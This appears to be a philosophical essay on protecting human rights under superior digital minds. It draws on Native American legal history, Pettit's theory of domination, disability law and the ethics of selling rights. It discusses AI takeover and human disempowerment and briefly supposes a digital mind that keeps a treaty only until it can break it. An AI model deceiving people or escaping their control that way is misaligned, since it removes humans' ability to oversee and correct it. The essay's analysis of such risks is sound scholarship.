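In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that the Cherokee had an unquestionable right to their land until they gave it up voluntarily. But it dismissed the case because only a foreign state could bring it, and the Cherokee Nation wasn't one. Chief Justice John Marshall called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" whose relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". He also doubted that judges could properly restrain Georgia's use of physical force. So the Cherokee were like wards whose guardian wouldn't help them, and they couldn't bring this case themselves.

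A year later, Marshall gave a much better account of what protection should mean. Georgia had sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary, to four years' hard labor for living in Cherokee territory without the license and oath that state law required of white residents. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. Marshall reasoned that a weak nation can accept a stronger one's protection without giving up its right to govern itself. Humans protected by superior minds would want to keep that right too.

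The ruling did the Cherokee little good. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until 1833, and the federal government never enforced the Cherokee's rights against the state. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokees to move west, and by a common estimate 4,000 of them died.

### A treaty that Congress could override

The Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 gave the Kiowa and Comanche a reservation and the kind of veto that humans might ask for. No later treaty could take any of their common land unless at least three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

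In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to give up most of the reservation, which the Apache now shared. The government's agent certified that there were 562 adult men, so 81 percent had signed. But payment records from the following year listed 639 men aged 21 or over, which would make the share 71 percent, or 63 percent counting everyone over 18. The tribes also said that interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre, but the agreement gave them about $1. In 1900 Congress put the agreement into effect anyway, through an act whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. The act changed some of the agreement's terms without asking the tribes.

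Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, but in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him without deciding whether there had been fraud or too few signatures. The Court held that the consent clause couldn't limit Congress's authority over "the care and protection of the Indians", because Congress might need to dispose of the land in an emergency. It didn't require an actual emergency, whereas modern human rights treaties require one before a state can suspend certain rights. The Court presumed that Congress had acted "in perfect good faith" and refused to examine its motives. The government had already opened the land to settlers while Lone Wolf's appeal was pending.

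The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025) explains that the Court relied on the earlier description of Native Americans as wards. If they were wards, Congress was responsible for looking after their land. This protective language therefore gave Congress more power over them, including the power to ignore what they had or hadn't agreed to.

According to EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, no court has overturned the decision, but more recent rulings indicate that the Constitution limits Congress's power over tribes, especially in matters of property and due process. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court upheld compensation to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the government had taken in 1877. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

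These cases suggest that a clear written right is not enough when the stronger party also enforces it. The Kiowa's consent clause was precise, but federal officials counted the signatures, Congress decided whether the count mattered, and a federal court declined to review the matter. A human veto would fail in the same way unless some of the records, judges and means of enforcement were outside the control of digital minds.

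The analogy is weaker in some other respects. Superior minds, unlike Georgians or colonial powers, might really be more able than the people they ruled. Nineteenth-century Americans badly wanted tribal land, while digital minds might want land less, or be more honest. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and always want to do what is right. Such a mind would keep a treaty that nobody could enforce, though humans might have trouble telling it apart from one that was only waiting for a chance to break the treaty.

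The most important difference is that humans start out as the stronger party. The Cherokee had no part in writing the United States Constitution, but humans will write the first laws that digital minds live under. However, humans might find it harder to recover from a mistake. The United States now recognizes the governments of more than 570 tribes, partly because Native Americans won votes, lawsuits and public sympathy. Votes and lawsuits might achieve much less against a digital majority that controlled the courts.

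### Why a kind master is still a master

Humans might not be free even if digital minds kept every promise. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that someone else is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interferer to consider people's interests as they themselves understand them. A slave with an easygoing master may do as he likes for years, but he isn't free, because the master could stop him at any time. A tax that citizens can contest and vote to abolish interferes with their choices without dominating them.

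Pettit's argument goes further than Shue's argument about the kindly dictator. Even if the dictator could guarantee that he would never stop feeding people, Pettit would say they were still living by his permission.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that humans might survive only at the computers' sufferance and, with luck, be kept as pets. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) uses Pettit's theory to argue that even this outcome would be a disaster, because a pet with a kind owner is still a pet. Sparrow thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", which means that rulers have to justify what they do and that people who aren't convinced can stop them, in the last resort by overthrowing them. Humans probably couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than humans at nearly everything.

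Sparrow thinks humans would not be free under a superintelligence even if it never wanted to hurt anyone, because it could if it wanted to. Humans would be free only if it were unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. Sparrow doubts that engineers could impose such a limit. He adds that making an AI's motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake it made about what was good for humans.

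Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. He expects humans to fail it with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as cats and dogs try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction. He concludes that if AI research really might produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do that research at all.

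Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, reaches a similar view through a different argument. He spent fifteen years disagreeing with Agar's case against radical human enhancement, and still thinks people who enhance themselves gradually will remain part of human society. But he now accepts Agar's reasoning when it is applied to machine minds. A power that humans can't understand would rule them even if it meant well. Hughes wants democratic governments to admit machine minds cautiously, the way a strict country admits immigrants, and to give them more legal status as they earn trust.

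People can fail to understand someone without being under their rule. Most patients can't follow everything a surgeon does, but they can refuse the operation. Hughes's point is stronger when combined with Sparrow's, because people can't make good use of a power to object if they can't tell when something is wrong. But Hughes wants the moral circle to include beings that are ready to live with humans "in rough equality", which could exclude a gentle super-patient just for being superior.

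The philosopher Thomas Simpson has objected that no one can ever be free in Pettit's sense, because enough of a person's neighbors could always join together and overpower them. Pettit's defenders can reply that unorganized neighbors aren't an agent and so don't have that power. This reply would be less convincing if the neighbors were digital copies that shared the same goals and could coordinate in seconds.

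Domination comes in degrees, so humans could ask for less of it even if they couldn't avoid it completely. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, notes that AI systems could develop institutions that limit their members' power over humans. A digital mind that wanted to harm a human would then have to get past other digital minds. Humans would still depend on those institutions, but no single mind could interfere with humans at will.

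### Whether people should want to be as free as possible

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) argues that Sparrow's reasoning would also show that people shouldn't want God to exist, because God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could overthrow God. People who would welcome a perfectly good God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the idea that people should want to be as free as possible.

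Luck imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that plans to attack every alien civilization that might become a threat. In that case, a friendly AI that could stop the attack would be better than one that could never act against human wishes. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, the most they can have under a power that interferes only when it is right to. He points out that parents dominate their young children, and that ending this domination completely would deprive children of care and intimacy. He doesn't claim that human adults are like children, and he isn't especially confident that a friendly AI would be a suitable ruler.

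His example is about harm to others, which even Mill allowed governments to prevent. It supports a power to stop humans from attacking aliens, but not a power to decide where humans live or what their schools teach. A joint court could have the first power without the second, and humans could argue their case there. The comparison with God also leaves out the practical difficulty of finding out whether a digital mind is perfectly good, which philosophers avoid with God by defining him that way.

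### Whether being well looked after could be enough

Some people think that how well humans live matters more than who is in charge. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI systems with the right goals could be much better, so refusing to hand decisions over to them could be a grave mistake. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* would accept a world where humans received less than 1 percent of all income, as long as they had a high standard of living and AI systems generally treated them well.

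Many people already choose to live where they can't vote. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of the United Arab Emirates, and hardly any of them can vote there. Most moved there for work, and presumably thought the wages were worth it. But they can usually go back to a country where they are citizens, whereas humans would have nowhere to go if digital minds governed the whole planet.

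Control also affects how well people live. In a 1976 study of 91 nursing home residents, the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin had staff encourage residents on one floor to make their own decisions, such as which night to watch a movie, and to look after a plant. On another floor, staff told residents that making them happy was the staff's job, and nurses watered the plants. Three weeks later, 93 percent of the first group had improved overall, while 71 percent of the second had become more debilitated. The study was small, compared only two floors, and involved minor decisions, which a kind guardian could allow forever.

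Wards may know things about their own welfare that a guardian doesn't. In 1899 the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache told Congress that the plan to turn them into farmers wouldn't work, because the climate made crops unreliable and they needed land for cattle. Congress then reserved 480,000 acres for grazing, but still took about two million. Being able to complain helped them, though the power to refuse would have helped far more. A superior mind might understand humans better than Congress understood the Kiowa, and humans would then have less to tell it that it didn't already know.

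Bales's distinctions make it easier to see what is in dispute. He separates three ways in which AI systems could disempower humans:

- Domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over humans. Power isn't always illegitimate. A good basketball coach has power over a team that has agreed to it.
- Incapacitation, in which humans lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food, shelter or company.
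- Disenfranchisement, in which humans lose their influence over how civilization develops.

Humans could suffer one of these without the others. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the Milky Way. Humans are then disenfranchised, since they have no say in most of what happens, but they aren't incapacitated.

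Bales doesn't settle how bad this would be, but suggests that it might depend on whether the AI civilization was morally good. If AI systems had moral status and far outnumbered humans, it might even be just for them to have most of the influence. But he adds that this wouldn't make it desirable to create them.

People who put welfare first have a good case for accepting disenfranchisement. It is hard to see why eight billion humans should direct a galaxy of other minds, or why most humans would be worse off if they didn't. The case for accepting incapacitation is much weaker, because part of living a good life is choosing it. So the guaranteed minimum should forbid incapacitation, limit domination as far as possible, and allow a lot of disenfranchisement outside human affairs.

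### What Zoopolis would offer humans

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka's *Zoopolis* (2011) describes how a more powerful species could respect a weaker one without simply keeping it comfortable. They think all sentient animals have basic rights, such as a right not to be killed or confined for human benefit. Animals also have further rights that depend on their relationship with humans:

- Domesticated animals, such as dogs and cows, are fellow citizens. Humans have to include their interests in the public good and learn what they want from how they behave.
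- Wild animals form sovereign communities. Humans may not take over their territory or manage their lives, though they may sometimes help, for example after a disaster.
- Animals that live among humans without depending on anyone's care, such as pigeons and foxes, are denizens. They may stay, but they have fewer claims and fewer responsibilities than citizens.

Humans could fit all three models. Those who lived in digital cities could be citizens, those in a human domain could be sovereign, and those who wanted little to do with either government could be denizens.

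The sovereignty model is the most useful for humans because Donaldson and Kymlicka don't require wild animals to govern themselves as well as humans could. A community only has to be competent to deal with the challenges it normally faces. Human communities would easily meet this standard, even if a digital government might be much better. The standard also allows limited help that leaves the community in charge.

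But humans decide what counts as an animal's territory and when it needs help. A wild deer that can run away from a road still can't go to court to stop one from being built. If digital minds gave humans only this kind of sovereignty, we would have a protected habitat but no way to defend its borders. Humans should get more than the model gives deer, because humans can negotiate and object. Humans who asked for even this much would also have to explain why they don't offer it to wild animals.

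### Help with decisions instead of a guardian

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which includes the power to sign contracts and manage their own money. Governments must give them access to any support they need to exercise that capacity. In supported decision-making, a helper might explain a lease in simpler words or tell a bank what the person wants, but the person decides.

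In 2014, the committee that monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities said that governments must replace guardianship with support. It said that if serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not their own view of the person's best interests. Peru and Colombia have since abolished most guardianship for disabled adults. Other governments think the committee goes too far. Australia, for example, maintains that the convention allows someone else to decide as a last resort. That seems reasonable for a patient in a coma who has left no sign of what they would want.

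Article 12 offers a good answer to Wikler. If one person is much less able than another, that can be a reason to give the less able person more help while leaving the final decision to them. A digital mind could summarize the million-word contract, warn a man that it was a bad deal and still let him sign it.

People can also keep the right to vote despite large differences in ability. Hungary took away Alajos Kiss's vote when a court placed him under partial guardianship because of a psychiatric condition. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary couldn't do this without assessing him individually. In 2013 the UN disability committee found that taking away someone's vote because of a disability is discrimination even after an individual assessment. Under the European ruling, superior minds might be able to test humans one by one and disqualify nearly all of them, but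 the committee's finding would rule out any test of ability.

Supported decision-making works badly if the helper wants something from the person. A woman who depends on her nephew to explain her bank statements may have trouble noticing that he is stealing from her. Article 12 therefore requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, with regular reviews by an independent authority. Humans who relied on digital minds for advice would face the same risk, since digital minds could use any energy that humans agreed to give up. The humans would need at least some advisers that gained nothing from what the humans decided, and reviewers who didn't depend on the same advisers.

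## Whether a person may give up the protections

Even someone with honest advisers and plenty of time to think might decide to give up one of these protections. A digital mind could offer a woman $100,000 never to vote again. She understands the offer, nobody has manipulated her, and she would rather have the money. Stopping her would mean treating her a little like someone who needs a guardian. But if she may accept, so may everyone else, and humans could lose all of these protections by agreeing to give them up.

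Making an entitlement untradeable protects it from other beings' claims, but its holder might still be free to sell it.

### Four ways to lose a right's protection

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, distinguishes several things that people often confuse:

- Waiving. The holder releases someone from a duty but keeps the right. A landowner who invites a stranger in can later ask him to leave.
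- Relinquishing. The holder gives up the right itself. Feinberg's example is a person who agrees to become a slave for life in return for $1 million, paid in advance to a favorite cause.
- Forfeiting. The holder loses the right through misconduct, as a negligent driver may lose a license.
- Annulment. The state cancels the right, whatever the holder wants.

An inalienable right, in Feinberg's sense, is one that its holder can't relinquish. He thinks Thomas Jefferson and the other American founders used the word this way. The usual word for a right that no government could ever take away was instead "indefeasible". An inalienable right may therefore give people little security. Congress took the Kiowa's land without their valid consent, which a rule against selling could not have prevented.

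A person can waive an inalienable right. Feinberg imagines someone who locks himself in a room, throws away the key and has food delivered at nine each morning. If he changes his mind at ten, he has to wait 23 hours, until the next delivery, to get out. He has given up his liberty for a while but not his right to it, because he can have his liberty back.

Some waivers are harder to withdraw than others. A patient can at any time cancel a living will, which refuses certain treatments in advance. Feinberg contrasts this with an imaginary spring festival where volunteers hunt each other through a forest for an hour. Nobody can withdraw during that hour, so each volunteer has in effect renounced his right to life until it ends. Feinberg thinks this differs from permanent renunciation only in degree. A floor therefore needs time limits on such waivers, since one that lasted sixty years would cover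 the rest of most people's lives.

Feinberg argued that voluntary euthanasia is compatible with an inalienable right to life. On the view he attributes to the founders, the right lets people choose whether to go on living, so a patient who asks a doctor to end his life is using his right rather than giving it up. This view is reasonable, but the patient can't reverse the choice after death, so any safeguards have to work beforehand.

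People should be able to forfeit very little of this protection. An attacker can lose some of it while his victim is defending herself, as human rights law already accepts. But if people could forfeit their food or their votes by committing ordinary crimes, whoever wrote the criminal law could remove anyone's protection.

### The case for letting people sell anything

Nozick thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. On his view, rights protect a person's choices, including the choice to give up a right. Anyone entitled to forbid the sale has a power over the seller's life that the seller never granted.

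Feinberg describes a similar position, which he calls extreme antipaternalism, that people can relinquish any right if their choice is informed, well considered and uncoerced. Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, finds much the same idea in Feinberg's later work, where a person's authority over their own life includes the power to waive or transfer almost all their rights to run it.

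The power to sell a right can make it more valuable. A woman who never votes might sell her vote for $100,000 and spend the money on treatment for her sick daughter. A ban on the sale would leave her with a vote she doesn't want and without that money for the treatment.

Feinberg suggests that an antipaternalist could still refuse to enforce slavery contracts, because the state may never have good enough evidence that someone chose slavery voluntarily. Hardly anyone who understood slavery would choose it. This argument is convincing for slavery but much less so for selling votes. About a third of eligible Americans don't vote even in presidential elections, so a person who sold a vote for $100,000 wouldn't seem confused.

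### Mill and Kuflik on promises that last for life

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that the law should not enforce a contract to become a slave. He reasoned that we respect people's choices for the sake of their liberty, and a person who agrees to become a slave gives up all later liberty. He concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone "should be free not to be free".

But many ordinary choices permanently reduce a person's freedom. Someone who refuses lifesaving treatment gives up all their future choices, and few liberals would force the treatment on them. Slavery seems different because another person then makes the choices. In *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, Sneddon (2001) argues that Mill and others misunderstand the problem, because freedom is a means and not a central value in itself. If so, how serious a sale is depends on what the freedom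 was for. A woman who sold one vote among millions could still choose her job, friends and religion, so Mill's argument gives little reason to stop her.

His discussion of time limits is more useful. He reports, with some sympathy, Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements involving personal services should bind people only for a limited period.

The philosopher Arthur Kuflik argued in 1984 that people can't sign away their moral autonomy. Someone who promises to obey another person in everything can't know that all the orders will be right, and will still be answerable for carrying them out. In *Computers in control* (1999), he argues that people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, whether human or computer, but can't reasonably give up what he calls "background-oversight" responsibility. They have to check from time to time that the expert is doing what they authorized, and be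 prepared to revoke that authority. A town could let a computer run its traffic lights, for example, but it shouldn't sign a contract never to switch the computer off.

Kuflik also warns that if people rely on computers so much that they lose touch with the experience behind the programs, they will magnify their own mistakes. He assumes here that humans designed the system's judgment, so the warning may not apply to a digital mind that has learned far more than its makers knew. There is still reason to keep oversight, because a reliable adviser can change or start working for somebody else. If humans can't tell whether it has changed, a formal review won't help much. It would be safer for its authority to expire unless people renewed it, though they might renew it out of habit.

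An argument from responsibility works best for decisions that affect other people, such as voting on laws. Kuflik also thinks people should do some private things themselves, such as choosing a gift for a friend or solving the daily crossword, which is good advice but would be a poor reason for a law.

### What happens when everyone sells

The best argument against selling votes is that it harms other voters. Suppose a community has a million voters, and keeping control of its own laws is worth $10,000 to each of them. If most people keep their votes, any one vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the community keeps control. A vote is then worth $1 to its holder ($10,000 divided by 10,000). A digital mind offers $100 for it.

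| | Most others keep their votes | Most others sell |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her vote | $10,000 | $0 |
| She sells her vote | $10,099 | $100 |

A voter who sells her vote is about $100 better off whatever the others do. The others face the same choice, so everyone sells. Each ends up with $100 instead of $10,000, and the buyer has paid $100 million for control that was worth $10 billion to the voters. The buyer could have bought just over half the votes for about $50 million, leaving the people who refused to sell with nothing.

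Everyone in this example judges their own interests correctly, but each sale of a vote also imposes a 1 in 10,000 risk on the other 999,999 voters. That risk costs each of them $1, or nearly $1 million altogether, while the seller gains $99. A ban on selling votes can therefore be justified without claiming to know better than the woman what is good for her.

The result depends on the price. If the buyer paid every voter $20,000, each would gain $10,000 overall, and digital minds might be rich enough to pay that. But children and people not yet born would lose their future share of control without getting any money. The sellers' money wouldn't be safe either, since the buyer would control the tax laws and could take it back the next year.

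The argument is weaker for more private entitlements. If a man sells a kidney, his neighbors still have both of theirs. But if most workers let an employer's system adjust their motivation, the few who refused might have trouble finding jobs.

### Rules against selling

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three ways the law can protect an entitlement. Under a property rule, a buyer can get the entitlement only at a price the owner accepts, as in most house sales. Under a liability rule, someone can take it without the owner's agreement by paying a price the state sets, as when a government takes a house to build a road. An inalienability rule forbids some or all sales even if both sides want them.

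A property rule would allow the $100 vote sales. A liability rule would be even worse for the floor, because a rich enough digital mind could take a human's vote or kidney by paying whatever a court thought it was worth. An inalienability rule would prevent the sales.

Calabresi and Melamed explain when banning a sale makes sense. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbors suffer. They could pay him not to sell, but each neighbor would be tempted to let the others pay. The state could instead tax the sale by an amount equal to the harm it does. But if the tax would be so high that nobody would pay it, banning the sale is simpler than working out the tax. In the vote example, the tax would be nearly $1 million on a sale for $100.

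People sometimes adopt rules to protect themselves from temptation. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song, and citizens may pass a bill of rights for a similar reason. A human community that voted to ban vote sales would be restricting itself in this way, though the ban would also bind the voters who opposed it.

Calabresi and Melamed warn that a rule against selling can secretly benefit somebody else. Officials may say that preserving open space in the suburbs will make the poor happier, when it mainly benefits people who already live there. Human politicians would have a similar interest in banning vote sales, because they would lose their jobs if digital minds bought the electorate's votes.

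### How the Dawes Act made tribal land saleable

Collier (1934), then the federal commissioner of Indian affairs, explains in *Indians At Work* that Native American tribes used to own reservation land in common. A member could occupy as much land as they could use and leave a house to their heirs, but couldn't sell the land. According to ICT's *How US Allotment Policy Devastated Native Lands*, the Cherokee and Creek passed laws in the 1830s that barred village leaders from selling land without the national council's permission, and executed some prominent leaders who did it anyway.

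The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide a reservation into individual plots, called allotments, whether or not the tribe agreed. According to the Department of the Interior's *Native American Ownership and Governance of Natural Resources*, each member usually received 80 or 160 acres, which the government held in trust, typically for 25 years. After that, the owner could sell the land and had to pay state and local taxes on it. The government often declared the rest of the reservation "surplus" and opened it to settlers.

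By the department's figures, tribal holdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, a loss of 65 percent. Collier gave similar figures of 136.3 million in 1887 and 47.3 million in 1933. NADP's *What Were the Results of Allotment?* (2023), an essay by the historian E. A. Schwartz, gives 136.4 million for 1887 and 72.7 million for 1920. Most of the loss had therefore happened by 1920.

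Owners who chose to sell account for only a small part of the land loss. FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a government training page, attributes most of it to surplus land. By a common estimate, tribes lost about 60 million acres as surplus or ceded land, while about 27 million acres of individual plots passed to new owners. Voluntary sales therefore explain at most about 30 percent of the loss, and the true share must be lower because some owners lost their plots when they couldn't pay the new taxes. The Native Governance Center's *Legacies of Allotment and Indigenous Resistance* describes officials taking plots out of trust without telling the owners, then selling the land for taxes the owners didn't know they owed. When an owner died, the heirs often couldn't divide the plot fairly, which forced a sale.

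Collier thought the Native Americans' own choices had been a "negligible factor". He was campaigning for a bill to end allotment, so he had a reason to blame only the law. He also wrote that the reservations that had escaped allotment still had at least as much land as before. But by Schwartz's figures, 47 reservations and other units that were still undivided in 1904 had together lost more than 37 percent of their land since 1887. Much of the loss was closer to annulment than to the owners giving something up.

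The Dawes Act therefore suggests that once owners can sell an entitlement, tax collectors and creditors can seize it. It is only weak evidence that people will foolishly sell whatever the law lets them sell. The Act also suggests that sales can harm people who never sold. *The Legacy of Allotment* (Christensen and Tatum, 2019) discusses how federal courts have used the effects of allotment to reduce the authority of tribal governments, even though Congress repudiated the policy in 1934. A family that kept its plot could still end up with a weaker government because so much of the surrounding land had gone to outsiders.

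Rules against selling also have drawbacks. Dippel, Frye and Leonard point out in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* that if owners can't transfer their land, it is worth less as security for a loan and they have less reason to invest in it. In 1934 Congress extended the trusts indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service's *Tribal Lands* (2025) notes that owners still generally can't sell or lease trust land without federal approval. Each generation of heirs has divided the plots further, and some now have more than 100 co-owners. The Department of the Interior has paid $1.69 billion to more than 123,000 people to consolidate the equivalent of about 3 million acres.

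Requiring a guardian's approval also gives the guardian power. If humans needed permission to sell their entitlements, other humans should decide whether to grant it, not the digital minds that wanted to buy them.

### The man who wanted to be thrown

In 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, took a job in which customers at discotheques threw him a short distance onto an air bed. He wore protective gear. The mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned one of these events. A lower court overturned the ban, but in 1995 France's highest administrative court restored it, ruling that the throwing was an affront to human dignity and that protecting dignity was part of keeping public order. The company stopped holding the events, and Wackenheim lost his job.

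Manuel Wackenheim complained that France's ban on dwarf throwing was itself an affront to his dignity. He said that there was no other work for people with dwarfism in France, and that dignity consisted in having a job. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) rejected his complaint. It found that the ban didn't discriminate against him, because only people with dwarfism could be thrown. The Committee accepted that the ban was necessary for public order, including considerations of dignity. But it decided only the discrimination complaint on the merits, so it never ruled on whether a person has a right to consent to such treatment.

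The charge of paternalism is much stronger against this ban than against a ban on vote sales. Wackenheim understood the job, could leave whenever he liked and took precautions against injury. The French government argued that the ban also protected the community he belonged to, and the shows may have encouraged people to treat others with dwarfism as objects. That would harm third parties, but the government would need evidence of it. Without it, Calabresi and Melamed would call the objection a moralism, meaning that the sale distresses people who merely know about it.

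Dignity would be a dangerous basis for limiting waivers if superior minds interpreted it. They could decide that dull jobs, religion and ageing are undignified for humans, and forbid them for the humans' own good. A human who wants to earn money by amusing digital minds should be allowed to, as long as he can quit without starving. A guaranteed income would have helped Wackenheim more than the ban did, though he might still have wanted to work.

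### Which protections a person could waive

Harm to others matters most for political voice and control over human affairs. For the other four candidate entitlements, the main concerns are whether the person chose freely and can change their mind.

| Candidate | What a person could waive | How long | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Medical treatment, or life itself where the law allows assisted dying | The person can withdraw at any time before death | Independent doctors and a waiting period. Nobody who would gain may pay for it or ask for it. |
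| Bodily integrity | One operation or donation | Until it is over, with a right to withdraw while stopping is still safe | New consent each time, and no contracts for future body parts |
| Freedom from manipulation | Attempts to change one habit, such as smoking | A few weeks | A trusted human who can stop it |
| Subsistence | Food or money already due | That delivery or payment only | Nobody can buy future payments or seize them for debt |
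| Political voice | Taking part in one election | Until the next election | A secret ballot, and penalties for buyers |
| Control over human affairs | Nothing alone, but a people could delegate a power by referendum | A few years | Automatic expiry, and enough trained humans to take the power back |

The ban on asking people to give up their lives is meant to protect them from pressure, even though a generous person might want to make the sacrifice. David Velleman argues in *Against the Right to Die* that the mere option of dying can harm a patient, even if patients never make mistakes about when death would benefit them. Once a patient has the option, his relatives may wonder why he doesn't take it, and he may have to explain why he is still alive. The man on the ventilator would feel this pressure keenly if everyone knew that his electricity could run 120 digital minds. He should still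 be free to refuse the ventilator for any reason, including generosity, because nobody should force treatment on him, but the law can stop the power company from raising the subject.

A person who donates marrow this year can refuse next year, but changes to the brain need more caution because they may alter the person who would have to object. The same problem limits how far a person can waive their freedom from manipulation. Someone who lets a digital mind change their desires needs a friend who will end the treatment if it goes beyond what the person originally wanted, even if the person now begs to continue. The friend could misjudge when that has happened, which is another reason to keep the waiver short.

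The question is easier to settle for subsistence. A woman can fast, give her groceries to a neighbor or gamble away this month's payment, and the next payment will still arrive. But she shouldn't be able to sell the next forty years of payments for a lump sum. This rule would stop some sensible people from starting businesses, but they could borrow against their other property.

People may stay home on election day, and if too many do, they can vote next time. A secret ballot makes votes hard to buy because the buyer can't check how someone voted. But the buyer can often check who turned up, so the law should also forbid paying people not to vote. Letting an AI guardian cast someone's vote would be riskier. If half the electorate chose the same guardian, its developer would control the result without paying anyone, so the law would need to cap how many votes any one guardian could cast.

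An individual can leave a human community but can't hand over its powers, because those belong to everyone in it. The community could lend a power for a few years, for example by letting digital minds run its hospitals. It shouldn't be able to give one up permanently, because the decision would also affect people who haven't been born.

The rule also has to bind the buyer. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, acting without their government's authority, signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in the east. The United States accepted the treaty and used it to justify removing the whole nation. Digital minds could probably find a few humans willing to sign almost anything, so a transfer should be void unless a human court confirms that the community approved it.
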